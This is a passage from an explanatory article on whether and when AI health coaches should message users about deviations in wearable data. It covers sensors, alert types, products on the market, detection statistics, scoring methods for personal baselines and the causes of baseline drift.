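# When an AI health coach should stay silent about changes it detects in wearable data

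## What wearables detect and what a coach can do about it

Suppose a user's heart rate during sleep has averaged about 56 beats per minute for the past month, and one night it averages 62. By morning, the user's health coach has access to this figure. A health coach here means software that interprets health data and gives advice, now usually using a language model. The increase may come from two glasses of wine, a warm bedroom, a hard evening workout or the first day of flu. Occasionally, such a change is an early sign of something a doctor could treat. The coach can either message the user about the change or stay silent.

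Watches, rings and bands use a person's past data to estimate a personal baseline, the range of values that is usual for that person. Software can then detect every deviation, meaning a reading or run of readings outside that range, so a coach has to decide daily whether to mention one. Most deviations are harmless, and a message about a harmless one can cause worry and needless tests. But if the coach stays silent about a serious one, the user may miss timely treatment.

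### What sensors measure and what software infers

A wearable's main sensor shines light into the skin and picks up the change in blood volume at each heartbeat, a method called photoplethysmography (PPG). The device counts the beats to get heart rate and uses the variation in time between them to get heart rate variability (HRV), a rough sign of bodily stress and recovery. Google computes HRV with a formula called RMSSD, which takes the difference between each gap and the next, squares the differences, averages the squares and takes the square root. Google's devices also track breathing rate, blood oxygen and skin temperature, and most of these metrics need at least three hours of good sleep.

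These figures are estimates. Skin temperature at the wrist changes with the bedding and the room as well as with a fever. Readings are becoming more frequent, though. Apple's Watch Series 12 takes a background heart rate reading every five seconds, 60 times as often as the Series 11. That should make averages steadier, but it also produces many more readings that can look unusual.

Wearables estimate other outputs much less directly. No wrist sensor measures insulin resistance, a weakened response to the hormone insulin that often precedes type 2 diabetes. Google Research recruited 1,165 people across the US for the WEAR-ME study, which tried to predict a standard blood-based index of insulin resistance from wearable data and routine blood tests. Google's consumer feature now estimates a trend in insulin resistance from several weeks of a wearer's data, without blood tests. *Track subtle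 changes in your body with Health Guardian features* (Thng, 2026), the company's announcement, describes the underlying model, which Google pretrained on over a trillion minutes of sensor data from 5 million users.

### Alerts from a baseline and alerts from a disease model

An alert is an unprompted message that tells the user about a deviation or a suspected condition. The simplest kind uses a fixed threshold. Apple sends a heart rate notification when the rate is above 120 or below 40 beats per minute while the wearer seems to have been inactive for ten minutes. The wearer can adjust these limits, but a rise from 56 to 62 is far from both.

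A baseline alert compares a user's current data with their own past data, because a heart rate change of six beats per minute may be large for one person and normal for another. The software only has to establish that last night was unusual for that user, which doesn't require a theory of any disease.

Developers build a population model of a disease by collecting sensor recordings from many people, using an accepted test to determine who has the disease, and training the model to tell the two groups apart. The model then scores new wearers by how closely their data resembles that of the people who had the disease. Apple's hypertension notification works this way. According to Apple's *Hypertension Notifications Validation Paper* (2025), it analyses PPG data over 30-day intervals for signs of high blood pressure and never shows a blood pressure reading. Google has a similar alert for atrial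 fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that raises the risk of stroke and often causes no symptoms.

The two methods can give opposite results. A person who has had high blood pressure for ten years has a steady baseline that already reflects it, so a baseline alert may never come, but a disease model has some chance of detecting it. A person with a cold departs sharply from their baseline but may look nothing like the hypertensive people in the disease model's training data.

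Hypertension alerts and baseline alerts also differ in what counts as a mistake. A week of arm-cuff readings will usually show whether a hypertension alert was right. A baseline alert reports a deviation from the wearer's baseline, and unless the sensor is faulty, that deviation is almost always real. The alert can be a false alarm only if someone has specified what kind of condition it is meant to detect and the wearer doesn't have one, and not every maker has specified this.

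### What is on the market in late 2026

Google sells both kinds in its Health Guardian suite, which went live on 24 September 2026 (Weaver, 2026, *Health Guardian features go live in Google Health*). Thng lists four features: trends in insulin resistance, blood pressure and breathing during sleep, and an emergency detector for dangerously low blood oxygen. Users get a monthly summary of noteworthy shifts in the trends, and a notification between summaries if a feature detects something that needs attention. The breathing feature also gives a figure every morning. Mehta (2026), in *Your Pixel Watch now flags your risk of hypertension and diabetes*, says the monthly summary highlights even the slightest changes, which would be a much looser filter than the one in Google's announcement.

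Google Health Coach, which runs on the company's Gemini models, explains the results but requires a subscription. Mehta reports that the trends are free on the Pixel Watch 3 and later, so some owners will receive a finding and have no coach to discuss it with. The coach also sends messages when there is no new finding. Google describes a morning message about sleep and readiness for the day, a breakdown after each workout and an evening recap. Some users found this too much. An August 2026 update let users hide the coach from the app's opening view, and TechRadar's *The latest Google Health update lets you hide the AI Coach* (2026) quotes a complaint about the coach "playing '20 questions' every morning".

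"Unusual trends" is a separate Google experiment, which began in Fitbit Labs and is now in Google Health Labs. It is open to selected Android users in the US aged 22 or over. The algorithm compares HRV, heart rate in non-REM sleep and breathing rate with a personal baseline over several days. When it finds a significant change, the user gets a notification and a request to log circumstances and symptoms. Google says that the algorithm is not validated for any specific health outcome, and that earlier studies linked its detections to respiratory illness, travel and alcohol. It also says that it sends the notification mainly to get timely survey answers. Putting the study's needs before the wearer's is reasonable in an opt-in research project but would be harder to defend in an ordinary product.

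Apple's Vitals app is more selective about notifications. After seven nights, it sets a typical range for each overnight metric, including heart rate, breathing rate, wrist temperature and, on the newest watches, HRV. It notifies the user the next morning only if multiple metrics fall outside their ranges, and lists possible factors such as alcohol, medication, elevation or illness. Wareable's *How the Apple Watch Vitals app works* puts the minimum at two metrics and calls the app a passive summary, not an active coach.

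Oura, which makes a sensor ring, calls its illness-warning feature Symptom Radar. Since June 2026 it has been part of a larger dashboard, Health Radar, which Oura is still rolling out country by country. Symptom Radar is on by default and reports no signs, minor signs or major signs of strain. It combines the two methods described above. A machine-learning model uses the member's last 30 days of data and demographic information, and it can report strain even when each metric is within its usual range. Oura's *Symptom Radar* states that the feature detects a shift in the readings but not its cause. Infection, a bad night's sleep, alcohol, hard training, jet lag, a vaccine or pregnancy can all produce the same pattern. Oura's *Health Radar* (2026) adds that a member may get a warning while feeling fine, or feel ill and get none.

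The six-beat night might show up as an outlier in Vitals, but Apple would send no notification because nothing else was out of range. Oura's model might report minor signs, depending on temperature and breathing. One night is probably too little data for Unusual trends, and it would barely show in a monthly Health Guardian trend. It would most likely appear in Google Health Coach's morning message, which goes out regardless and has to have a topic.

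### The coach's options

None of these makers has to choose between an alarm and nothing. In rising order of intrusiveness, a coach can do the following:

1. Record only. The reading goes into the chart, where the user can look at it, and the coach does nothing more with it.
2. Answer if asked. The coach keeps the deviation at hand for its replies. A user who asks about feeling tired learns of the six beats without having mentioned heart rate.
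3. Include it in a periodic summary. By the end of the month, one odd night has either faded into the average or turned out to be the start of a trend.
4. Ask a question, for instance whether the user drank alcohol or slept badly. The answer supplies what the sensors lack, but the question already reveals that something looked unusual.
5. Notify. The user gets a message that describes the deviation or names a suspected condition, perhaps with a suggestion such as resting or taking a cuff reading.
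6. Call for help. Google's Breathing Emergency Detection, an opt-in feature available in some European countries, can phone emergency services if blood oxygen drops dangerously low and the wearer becomes unresponsive.

The order is approximate, because a question without context at seven in the morning may unsettle some people more than a notification that includes a likely explanation. Products also combine the steps, as Unusual trends does when it sends a notification followed by a question.

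Silence means that the coach sends no unprompted messages, while the data stay visible and the coach answers questions truthfully. A silent coach can still record changes. Sending a scheduled summary, however mild, is not silence, because the user did not ask for it. Arguments for fewer alerts do not justify deceiving users, for example by denying a detected change in heart rate when a user asks about it.

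Staying silent is also different from giving an all-clear. When Oura's Blood Pressure Signals feature finds no pattern in its 30-day window, it displays no result and stays in a neutral state labelled "actively monitoring". A green tick would imply that the user's blood pressure is normal, which the ring cannot establish.

### Test terms and the two errors

Four terms from medical testing describe how well a detector works. *Smartwatch Screening for Hypertension*, from the American Academy of Family Physicians, reports figures on Apple's hypertension notification for three of them.

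- Sensitivity is the share of real cases that a detector flags. At 41.2%, the notification reaches about 412 of every 1,000 wearers who have undiagnosed hypertension.
- Specificity is the share of people or days without the condition that a detector leaves unflagged. At 92.3%, about 923 of every 1,000 wearers without hypertension get no alert, and 77 get a false one.
- Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that turn out to be right. If 200 of 1,000 wearers have undiagnosed hypertension, those rates give about 82 correct alerts and 62 false ones, a value of 57%.
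- Overdiagnosis is the correct detection of a condition that would never have harmed the person, such as a brief spell of atrial fibrillation in someone who would never have had a stroke from it.

To a first approximation, sensitivity and specificity depend only on the detector. Positive predictive value, the chance that an alert is right, also depends on who wears the device. For hypertension alerts, it varies with characteristics such as age (University of Utah Health, 2026).

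A coach can err by speaking needlessly or by staying silent when it should have spoken. With a given detector, reducing one error usually increases the other. If a coach sends a message when resting heart rate rises by four beats per minute instead of six, it will miss fewer infections but send more messages about increases caused by drinking wine.

Needless messages are easier to detect than wrongful silences. A user who gets a needless message may complain or turn off notifications, but no one has a reason to report a message that never came. Google's Unusual trends study tries to find wrongful silences by asking participants every week how they feel, whether or not the algorithm has detected anything. Silence can also do harm if users take it for good news. The Independent's *Warning issued over Apple Watch blood pressure alert* quotes researchers who fear that false reassurance will keep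 some people with undiagnosed hypertension from proper screening, and an editorial pointing out that 59% of Apple Watch wearers with undiagnosed hypertension will get no alert.

An alert can be correct and still do no good, as overdiagnosis shows, so engineers cannot fully solve the problems of needless alerts and wrongful silence by improving specificity and sensitivity. Much the same is true of small changes. If the six extra beats turn out to be the first day of a cold, an alert would have been correct. It would have allowed a user about to visit a frail parent to postpone the visit, but a user with no such plans would have gained only a day's notice of a sore throat.

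## How a personal baseline is built and a deviation scored

A resting heart rate of 62 beats per minute is ordinary, so a doctor who saw only last night's reading would have no reason to remark on it. The reading is informative only when compared with the user's earlier nights, and how informative it is depends on how widely those nights vary.

### Differences between people and within one person

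In *Inter- and intraindividual variability in daily resting heart rate*, Quer, Gouda and colleagues (2020) analysed data from 92,457 Fitbit users in the United States. They included only days with at least 20 hours of wear, and only people with at least two such days a week for 35 weeks or more, leaving almost 33 million daily values. Each person's average resting heart rate fell between 40 and 109 beats per minute. The standard deviation (SD) of these averages, a measure of how far values typically lie from their mean, was 7.7 beats. Sex, age, body mass index and sleep duration together explained no more than 10% of the differences between people, so a table of normal values by age and sex would hardly narrow the range.

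Resting heart rate varied much less from day to day in one person than it did between people, with a day-to-day standard deviation (SD) of about 3 beats per minute. For a man whose rate is usually 52, a reading of 64 is four SDs above his normal. A check against the population range would miss it, because 64 is near the middle of the 50 to 80 range that covered 95% of the men in the study.

The index of individuality, a measure from laboratory medicine, divides the variation within a person by the variation between people. According to *Post-analytical laboratory work*, a set of Croatian recommendations, population ranges become less useful when the index is below 1.4, and especially when it is below 0.6. The Fitbit figures give an index of 3.03 / 7.7, or about 0.4.

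The SD of 3 is an average. Readings varied most in women in their early thirties, partly because resting heart rate can follow the menstrual cycle, and least in people over 60. Resting heart rate also varied by 2 beats per minute with the seasons, from a high in the first week of January to a low at the end of July. That change is too slow to affect a comparison between neighbouring nights, but it matters if a baseline is several months old.

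Quer and colleagues also counted episodes of unusually high readings. They defined an episode as at least three consecutive readings within five days, each more than two SDs above the average of the person's previous 20 readings. Users had a median of three episodes over up to two years, and the middle half had between two and five. If nights were independent and followed a bell curve around a known baseline, three such readings in a row would occur about once in 230 years. So most episodes probably reflect something that lasted for days, either in the body or in how the device measured it. The study had no clinical data, so it could not connect the episodes to illness.

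### Comparable nights

Software needs a single definition of resting heart rate before it can compare nights, and products define it differently. Fitbit's proprietary formula estimates the rate a person would have lying down just after waking. *Passive wearable physiology tracks a state-level material-hardship gradient in resting heart rate* (2026) instead takes the median of many brief daytime readings, most of them presumably at rest. Li, Dunn and colleagues (2017), in *Digital Health*, monitored 43 people with a wrist device and found that daytime heart rates averaged 12.5 beats per minute above nighttime ones. A coach that mixed daytime and nighttime figures could calculate a large deviation for a person whose body had not changed.

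Overnight readings are easier to compare because the wearer is doing the same thing each time. *Real-time alerting system for COVID-19 and other stress events using wearable data* (Alavi, Bogu and colleagues, 2021) found that overnight readings detected infection substantially better than all-day readings because they left out brief effects of daytime stress and exercise.

### Scoring one metric over time

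The simplest score is a subtraction. *Assessment of Prolonged Physiological and Behavioral Changes Associated With COVID-19 Infection* takes each day's resting heart rate and subtracts the person's baseline average. Six beats then count the same for everyone. The z-score corrects for this by dividing by the person's own SD:

z = (x − m) / s

Here x is last night's value, and m and s are the mean and SD of the baseline nights. Software often calculates m and s from a rolling window, such as the latest 20 readings. With a mean of 56 and an SD of 3, a night at 62 has a z-score of 2. If the values follow a bell curve, about 2.3% of nights reach that level by chance, or roughly eight nights a year.

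A rolling window gradually includes more of the change it is meant to detect. After five nights around 62, high readings make up a quarter of a 20-night window. The mean has risen to 57.5 and the SD to about 4, so a sixth night at 62 has a z-score of only 1.1. *Continuous Monitoring of Heart Rate Variability in Free-Living Conditions Using Wearable Sensors* (Gaur, 2024) addressed this by excluding earlier anomalies from the baseline and leaving a gap of about 24 hours between baseline and current data. But if the user's normal has changed, software that excludes every unusual reading may never adjust.

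A running median is less sensitive to single odd nights. If six nights lie between 55 and 57 and a seventh is 68, the mean is 57.6 but the median is still 56. Alavi and colleagues used a running median in NightSignal, an algorithm from Stanford University that looks for early signs of infection. It works in four steps:

1. Average the heart rate readings between midnight and 7 a.m., using only periods in which the wearer took no steps.
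2. Take the median of all nightly averages so far. This is the baseline.
3. Put the night into one of three classes: less than 3 beats above the baseline, 3 beats above it, or at least 4 beats above it.
4. Pass the class to a finite state machine, a set of states with fixed rules for moving between them.

NightSignal keeps track of recent nights by moving between six states (three green, two yellow and one red). It raises a red alert only after two consecutive nights at least 4 beats above the baseline. For a user with a baseline of 56, a night at 62 followed by one at 57 does not trigger a red alert, but 62 followed by 60 triggers one on the second morning. Requiring a second high night filters out many short-lived causes. One participant's heart rate rose after they drank alcohol, but never by enough or for long enough to trigger a red alert.

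The thresholds are in beats, so they are the same for everybody. Alavi and colleagues chose 3 beats as the warning level because participants' running medians typically moved within a 3-beat range over three months. But people whose readings vary more from night to night will cross a fixed threshold by chance much more often. If nights are independent, someone with an SD of 2 beats will have two chance readings in a row at +4 or higher about once in 1,900 nights, compared with about once in 22 for someone with an SD of 5.

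Neither a z-score threshold nor NightSignal is good at finding a small rise that persists. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up small excesses from night to night:

C(tonight) = the larger of 0 and C(last night) + z − k

The allowance k, often 0.5, stops ordinary variation from accumulating in C. The software flags a deviation when C passes a limit, often 4 or 5. The six-beat night, with its z-score of 2, would add 1.5 to C, and three average nights would then bring C back to zero.

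Alavi and colleagues ran a more elaborate version on hourly Fitbit data. It takes its baseline from a 28-day sliding window and sets the allowance at the 95th percentile of baseline values. It then checks whether the accumulated excess is larger than expected from the person's own baseline period. After a first alarm, the status turns red if the accumulated excess keeps rising over two successive 12-hour periods.

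The table below applies the three methods to invented patterns for a user with a baseline of 56 and an SD of 3. The baseline stays fixed, and the CUSUM uses an allowance of 0.5 and a limit of 4.

| Pattern | z-score above 2 | NightSignal red alert | CUSUM above 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One night 7 beats high | Yes (2.3) | No | No (1.8) |
| Two nights 4 beats high | No (1.3) | Yes, on the second night | No (1.7) |
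| Two weeks 2.5 beats high | No (0.8) | No | Yes, on night 13 |

Each pattern triggers exactly one of the methods, so a developer who chooses a scoring method also chooses which kinds of change the coach can find. That choice comes before anyone considers which changes are worth a message.

### Combining several metrics

Wearables track several metrics, and checking each one separately produces many chance deviations. With five independent metrics and a limit of two SDs in either direction, at least one will be out of range on about 21% of nights, and at least two on about 2%. This helps explain why Apple's Vitals app notifies users only when there are multiple outliers, although real metrics are not independent and Apple's ranges may not be two SDs wide.

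The Mahalanobis distance combines the metrics into one score and takes account of how they usually move together. For two metrics with z-scores z₁ and z₂ and a usual correlation r, it is the square root of

D² = (z₁² − 2r·z₁·z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − r²)

Heart rate and HRV tend to move in opposite directions. For a user in whom their correlation is −0.6, a heart rate 1.5 SDs above baseline and an HRV 1.5 SDs below it give a Mahalanobis distance of 1.7. If both are 1.5 SDs above baseline, the distance is 3.4, because that combination is rarer for this user. A larger distance doesn't necessarily mean a more worrying change, since the pattern expected in an infection is the first one, which scores lower.

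Gaur used this distance in an eight-month study of 59 people, most of them police or public health staff, who wore Garmin watches. The watches also recorded during the day, so the software had to separate the effects of illness from those of movement. Heart rate varies widely with activity. The man Li and colleagues followed most closely averaged 68 beats per minute asleep, 101 walking and 145 running. Gaur's software compared each reading only with past readings at a similar activity level. It treated zero steps per minute as rest and 140 or more as high activity. For readings in between, it used past readings with step counts within 30% of the current one. It then calculated z-scores for the gap between heartbeats and two measures of HRV, smoothed them over an hour and computed the distance from the healthy baseline.

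The resulting risk score had a threshold of 15, which came from an earlier experiment in which researchers exposed volunteers to influenza and monitored them with electrocardiogram sensors. Gaur acknowledges that this threshold may not be the best one for a watch's optical sensor.

Disease models can also start from personal baselines. *Detection of Common Respiratory Infections, Including COVID-19, Using Consumer Wearable Devices* (Esmaeilpour, Natarajan and colleagues, 2024) tests a Fitbit algorithm that converts breathing rate, heart rate and two measures of HRV into z-scores against each user's own baseline, which removes differences between users. A neural network then uses five days of these scores, along with age, gender and body mass index, to classify the day as positive or negative for infection, based on a pattern learned from other people's infections.

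### How large a change has to be

When a coach compares Tuesday night with Wednesday night, both readings contain noise. Laboratories face the same problem with two blood tests from one patient, and they use the reference change value, which *Moving percentage of failed delta checks* credits to Harris and Yasaka. For a metric measured in beats, it is

reference change value = 1.96 × √2 × SD

The √2 is there because the variances of two independent readings add. With an SD of 3, each reading has a variance of 9, so their difference has a variance of 18 and an SD of 4.24. Multiplying that SD by 1.96, which covers 95% of a bell curve, gives 8.3 beats. Two single nights have to differ by about that much before noise becomes an unlikely explanation.

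Laboratories estimate measurement error and biological variation separately and combine them in the classic formula, but an SD calculated from a wearable's past readings already includes both. *Models to estimate biological variation components and interpretation of serial results* points out that the formula also assumes everyone varies by the same amount, which is untrue of heart rate. *Prediction interval* shows how to use a patient's own repeated results instead. With only ten results, the multiplier rises from 1.96 to 2.26 because the SD is uncertain.

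A smaller change counts as a deviation when one night is compared with a month's average instead of another single night, because the average is much less noisy. For 30 baseline nights, the limit is 1.96 × 3 × √(1 + 1/30), or 6.0 beats, so a rise from 56 to 62 is right at the limit. If the coach checks only for increases, the multiplier drops to 1.65 and the limit to 5.0, which the same rise clearly exceeds. Whether that night counts as a deviation can therefore depend on a statistical convention that has no bearing on the user's health.

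Averaging over a week helps more. If the seven nights were independent, the SD of their average would be 3 / √7, or 1.1 beats, and two weekly averages would need to differ by only 3.1 beats. Neighbouring nights are not independent, however, because a cold, a holiday or a phase of the menstrual cycle affects several in a row. If each night has a correlation of 0.5 with the next, and the correlation halves with every further night, seven nights carry about as much information as three independent ones. The necessary difference between two weeks far enough apart to be independent then rises to 4.9 beats. The correlation of 0.5 is only an illustration, and a coach would have to estimate it from the user's own data.

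Averaging also hides short events. Two feverish nights at 6 beats above normal raise the weekly average by 1.7 beats, which is below either limit.

Repeated checking raises the chance of a false alarm. *Current and emerging concepts in biological and analytical variation* notes that the formula is for two results and needs adjusting when there are more. A coach that makes 52 weekly comparisons a year at the 95% level would detect two or three "significant" changes on average, even if nothing happens to the user.

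HRV needs a further correction because its values are skewed, with more room to rise than to fall. The logarithmic version of the formula accounts for this by setting unequal limits. If a user's HRV typically varies by 20% from night to night, one reading has to be 73% higher or 42% lower than another to stand out. If the first reading is 50 milliseconds, the second would have to be above 87 or below 29. Many of the overnight changes an app could report in a morning message would fall well within those limits.

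### Minimum data, missing nights and sensor error

NightSignal needs seven nights of data to build a baseline. By then, its running median was within 2 beats per minute of the three-month baseline for over 80% of participants. The Fitbit infection algorithm needs 18 days, and another of the Stanford algorithms uses a month.

The difference arises partly because an SD is harder to estimate than a mean. With a true SD of 3 beats, seven independent nights give the mean to within about 1.1 beats, but the estimated SD is typically off by nearly 30%, so a z-score calculated after one week may be much less precise than it looks. Eighteen nights reduce the error in the SD to about 17%. NightSignal can start early because it uses fixed thresholds and never calculates an SD.

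Those first nights also have to be typical. Gaur assumed that people were healthy in their first week unless they reported otherwise. A user who starts wearing a new watch while sick with flu gets a baseline that is too high, so their recovery then appears as a deviation.

Software handles gaps in the data in different ways. NightSignal fills in at most one missing night, using the average of the nights on either side. The Stanford CUSUM restarts after more than 14 days without data. The Fitbit algorithm makes a prediction only if it has data from at least three of the last five nights. In Esmaeilpour and colleagues' study, 89 of the 577 people enrolled never wore the watch often enough to get a prediction.

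Wearable data also tends to be missing when it is most needed. Participants in Gaur's study reported 21 cases of influenza or COVID-19, and 12 of those cases had no watch data. Some people had stopped wearing the watch when they fell ill. A coach without recent data should therefore not treat the absence of a deviation as a normal result, particularly if a user asks whether anything has changed.

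Sensor error has a limited effect on heart rate deviations. A watch that always reads 2 beats per minute too high also produces a baseline 2 beats too high, so the error cancels. Random error with an SD of 1 beat raises a natural SD of 3 beats to only 3.2. Switching devices is riskier. In a study by Alavi and colleagues, 15 participants had data from both a Fitbit and an Apple Watch. For 14 of them, the median difference on nights recorded by both devices was 2 beats, half the threshold for a NightSignal red alert.

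HRV is far more sensitive to missed beats than average heart rate is. Suppose a sensor misses one beat in five minutes at 60 beats per minute. The average heart rate barely changes, but two normal gaps of one second become a single gap of two seconds. If the true HRV, calculated as RMSSD, was 40 milliseconds, the measured value rises to about 91. Gaur counted only gaps between 0.3 and 1.5 seconds as valid, which would remove this error. The median participant lost 30% of the heartbeat data to such cleaning.

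### What a score leaves out

All these scores measure the size, duration or rarity of a change, but they don't identify its cause. Stanford Medicine's *smartwatch can detect early signs of illness* (2020) reports that the university's algorithm could not distinguish COVID-19 from a common cold, and that long flights, menstrual cycles and high altitude could also trigger alerts.

In the study by Li and colleagues, a method that looked for peaks in a 58-year-old man's resting heart rate over 679 days picked out all four of his periods of illness or inflammation, including the start of Lyme disease, a bacterial infection spread by ticks. It also picked out four periods in which he reported no illness. The researchers could explain some of the peaks because he was having frequent medical tests, but an ordinary user has no such test results.

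*VitalAgent* (2026) describes a monitoring agent whose records include a person's baseline resting heart rate, the current deviation from it and a summary of the evidence behind any alert. A coach can use these records to state correctly that the user's resting heart rate is 6 beats per minute above their baseline. To explain why, even a coach that uses a language model needs information from outside the score, such as whether the user had been drinking.

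## How baselines drift

A z-score of 2 marks a night as unusual only if the mean and SD behind it still describe the user. Over months, they often stop doing so because of baseline drift, a slow change in what is normal for a person or in how the device measures it. Drift can come from changes in the user's body, circumstances or device. Some of these changes happen in a single night, but they also leave the baseline out of date.

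### Changes in the body

The menstrual cycle moves resting heart rate by nearly as much as a typical person's day-to-day standard deviation. *A Novel method for quantifying fluctuations in wearable derived daily cardiovascular parameters* (Jasinski, Presby and colleagues, 2024) analysed 45,811 cycles from 11,590 wearers of the WHOOP wristband, whose maker ran the study. In women not using hormonal birth control, resting heart rate was lowest around day 5, at 1.8 beats per minute below the cycle's average, and highest around day 26, at 1.6 beats above it. The average difference between the last week of the cycle and days 2 to 8 was 2.7 beats, compared with 0.3 in women on the pill. *Pulse Rate Measurement During Sleep Using Wearable Sensors* (Shilaih, de Clerck and colleagues, 2017) used urine tests to date ovulation in 91 women and found a larger difference of 3.8 beats between menstruation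 and the middle of the phase after ovulation.

A baseline built in one week can therefore mislead. A woman who starts wearing a watch just after her period may spend the end of her cycle about 3 beats per minute above her baseline, which is NightSignal's warning level. A baseline that covers a whole cycle roughly halves the error. HRV is less predictable. *Wearable-Derived Heart Rate Variability Across the Menstrual Cycle*, a 2026 review, reports that HRV usually falls late in the cycle, but some studies found no change, and the pattern depends on the type of contraceptive.

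Pregnancy causes a larger and longer-lasting change. In *Changes in Heart Rate, Heart Rate Variability, Breathing Rate, and Skin Temperature*, which studied women wearing a sensor bracelet, mean resting heart rate rose from 61.5 beats per minute in week 8 to 67.1 in week 35. *Remote multimodality monitoring of maternal physiology* reports medians of 72.2 in week 13, 78.3 in week 35 and 66.0 after the birth. The rise is uneven. *Temporal Trajectories in Sleep, Temperature Trends, Cardiorespiratory, and Activity Metrics*, which used Oura ring data, found an early peak in week 5, a dip in week 9 and a second peak in week 32, followed by a sharp drop at birth.

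Endurance training and weight loss tend to lower resting heart rate over months. Ageing is too slow to affect a baseline that covers only the past month, but it matters for one that never updates.

Other changes have no obvious cause. De Silva, Stirling and colleagues studied students at the University of Notre Dame in Indiana who wore Fitbits for up to four years (*Infradian rhythms of human heart rate reveal distinct multiday cycle periods*, 2026). For each of the 525 students with enough data, the researchers averaged the lowest 30% of each day's heart rate readings and searched these daily averages for repeating cycles of four days or longer. They counted a cycle only if the recording was at least three times as long.

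De Silva and colleagues found at least one significant cycle in 70% of the students and two or more in 36%. About 20% had a weekly cycle and 12% a monthly one. Among students with long enough recordings, 26% had a cycle of about ten weeks, 48% had one of about six months, and 36% had a yearly one. Men accounted for 77% of the weekly cycles and women for 97% of the monthly ones. When the researchers removed the effects of weekday, moon phase and season, the share of students with a weekly cycle fell to 6%, so most weekly cycles probably followed the calendar. But 64% of the students still had some cycle, and ten-week cycles became slightly more common.

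The ten-week cycle needs confirmation. De Silva and colleagues tested many cycle lengths in many people, so some of the cycles must be chance findings, as they acknowledge. The students also shared a university timetable, and its terms and breaks could produce cycles of several weeks that adjusting for season would not remove. Because the analysis standardised each student's heart rate, the percentages show how common the cycles are but not how many beats per minute heart rate changes over a cycle.

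### Changes in circumstances

Soltani, Viswanath and colleagues (2025), in *Testing the Impact of Intensive, Longitudinal Sampling on Assessments of Statistical Power*, compared heart rate during sleep on weekend nights (Friday and Saturday) and other nights in 46,217 Oura wearers between January and October 2020. The median was 62.5 beats per minute on weekend nights and 61.4 on other nights. They then split the wearers into quarters by each person's weekend change. The median change was +3.2 beats per minute in the top quarter, +1.3 and +0.4 in the middle two, and −0.5 in the bottom quarter.

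Sorting people by their own results exaggerates such differences, but not by much here. For people with all 41 weeks of data and a nightly SD of 3 beats, chance alone would put the top and bottom medians about 0.9 beats apart. The actual gap was 3.7 beats. So a coach that subtracted the average weekend effect of about 1 beat from everyone's readings would undercorrect the top quarter's readings and make the bottom quarter's less accurate.

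Learning one person's weekend pattern takes months. Among people whose pattern reached statistical significance, it took a median of 12 pairs of weekend and weekday nights. That median is optimistic because it excludes random draws that never reached significance, and these people typically reached it in fewer than 10 of 100 draws. For about a fifth of all wearers, the pattern never reached significance.

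Seasons may affect the daily timing of heart rate more than its average. Quer and colleagues found a seasonal range of 2 beats per minute in resting heart rate. Zhang, Folarin and colleagues (2024), in *Longitudinal Assessment of Seasonal Impacts and Depression Associations on Circadian Rhythm*, followed 543 people with a history of depression in three European countries. Their mean daily heart rate stayed within half a beat per minute of its winter level, but the daily peak came 68 minutes later in summer than in winter. NightSignal uses the same clock hours all year, so a later body clock could change its result even if the user's daily average stayed the same. A flight across several time zones can shift the body clock relative to local time within a day.

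Starting a new medicine can change a person's heart rate. *Effect of glucagon-like peptide-1 receptor agonists on heart rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) pooled 12 trials of GLP-1 drugs, which doctors prescribe for weight loss and diabetes. Compared with placebo, the drugs raised heart rate by an average of 3.5 beats per minute. The average rise was 2.1 for tirzepatide, 3.4 for injected semaglutide and 7.3 for orforglipron, though the orforglipron figure comes from a single mid-stage trial. *Changes in Heart Rate Associated with Exenatide Once Weekly*, which pooled trials in type 2 diabetes, found a rise by week 2, but some patients' heart rates fell. Beta-blockers, which treat high blood pressure and several heart conditions, slow the heart and can also blunt the rise that an infection would normally cause.

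Suppose the user with a baseline of 56 and an SD of 3 starts semaglutide and has the average response. If the baseline stays at 56, the share of nights with a z-score above 2 rises from about 2% to 19%, although the user is no sicker than before.

### Changes in the device

Sturrock, Moineddin and colleagues (2025), in *The effect of software and hardware version on Apple Watch activity measurement*, compared the week before an upgrade with the week after it in 253 Canadian Apple Watch users. Recorded exercise minutes fell by 8% after the update from version 6 to 7 of the watch's operating system, rose by 13% after the update from 7 to 8, and fell by 9% after the update from 8 to 9. As a control, the researchers compared the two weeks before each upgrade with each other. Exercise had risen by 10% just before the update from 6 to 7, so part of the later fall may have been a return to normal,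 but the rise after the update from 7 to 8 could not be explained this way.

New hardware made no measurable difference, but the study included only 97 hardware changes and could not separate the effects of different models. It also didn't test resting heart rate, for which the best evidence is the 2-beat difference Alavi and colleagues found between a Fitbit and an Apple Watch on the same nights.

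HRV is more exposed. Apple (2026) advertises that the Watch Series 12 measures HRV up to 24 times more often than before. Michalak (2026), in *Apple Watch Series 12 and iOS 27*, argues that a rolling baseline spanning the upgrade can move without any change in the body. Michalak, who works for a company that sells wearable-data software, offers no measurements, but the argument is sound if the extra readings come from different times of day. Apple has also started giving other companies' apps the RMSSD version of HRV, but without past values, so an app that switches to it has to start a new baseline.

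Wearable data can change even after it is recorded. A post from Beiwe, a research platform for smartphone and wearable data, describes one man's Apple Watch HRV history, exported in September 2020 and again in April 2021. The 640 days that appeared in both exports should have had identical values. The means were close, at 52 and 55 milliseconds, but the SD fell from about 35 to 24, and the correlation between the exports was only 0.67. A day 48 milliseconds above the mean would have had a z-score of 1.4 in the first export and 2.0 in the second. This is one person's data, but it gives developers a reason to store the readings behind each baseline instead of downloading them again.

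A looser strap can also change the readings. *From Biosignals to Bedside*, a 2026 review, lists wear on the sensor contacts, changed wearing habits and software updates as ordinary causes of drift.

### Fast and slow baselines

The obvious answer to drift is to let the baseline adapt. An exponentially weighted baseline does this by moving a fixed fraction of the way towards each new reading:

new baseline = old baseline + w × (tonight's reading − old baseline)

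With a weight w of 1/30, one night at 62 moves a baseline of 56 to 56.2. If the change lasts, the baseline gradually absorbs it, covering half the distance to the new level in about 20 nights.

Now suppose an illness such as an overactive thyroid raises the user's heart rate by 0.05 beats a day. At first, the baseline falls behind. But each night it closes one-thirtieth of the gap, so the gap stops growing when one-thirtieth of it equals the daily rise:

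gap / 30 = 0.05, so gap = 1.5 beats

That is half an SD, so the rise itself never comes near a limit of 2 SDs, even though the user's heart rate climbs from 56 to 60.5 beats per minute over 90 days. The rise does make chance alerts more common, from about one night in 44 to one in 15, but each alert would flag a single odd night and miss the three-month climb.

Heart rate rises even more slowly in pregnancy. The bracelet study's figures work out to about 0.03 beats per minute each day, which would put a new reading less than 1 beat per minute above a monthly baseline. A coach that relies on that baseline could miss the change for much of a pregnancy.

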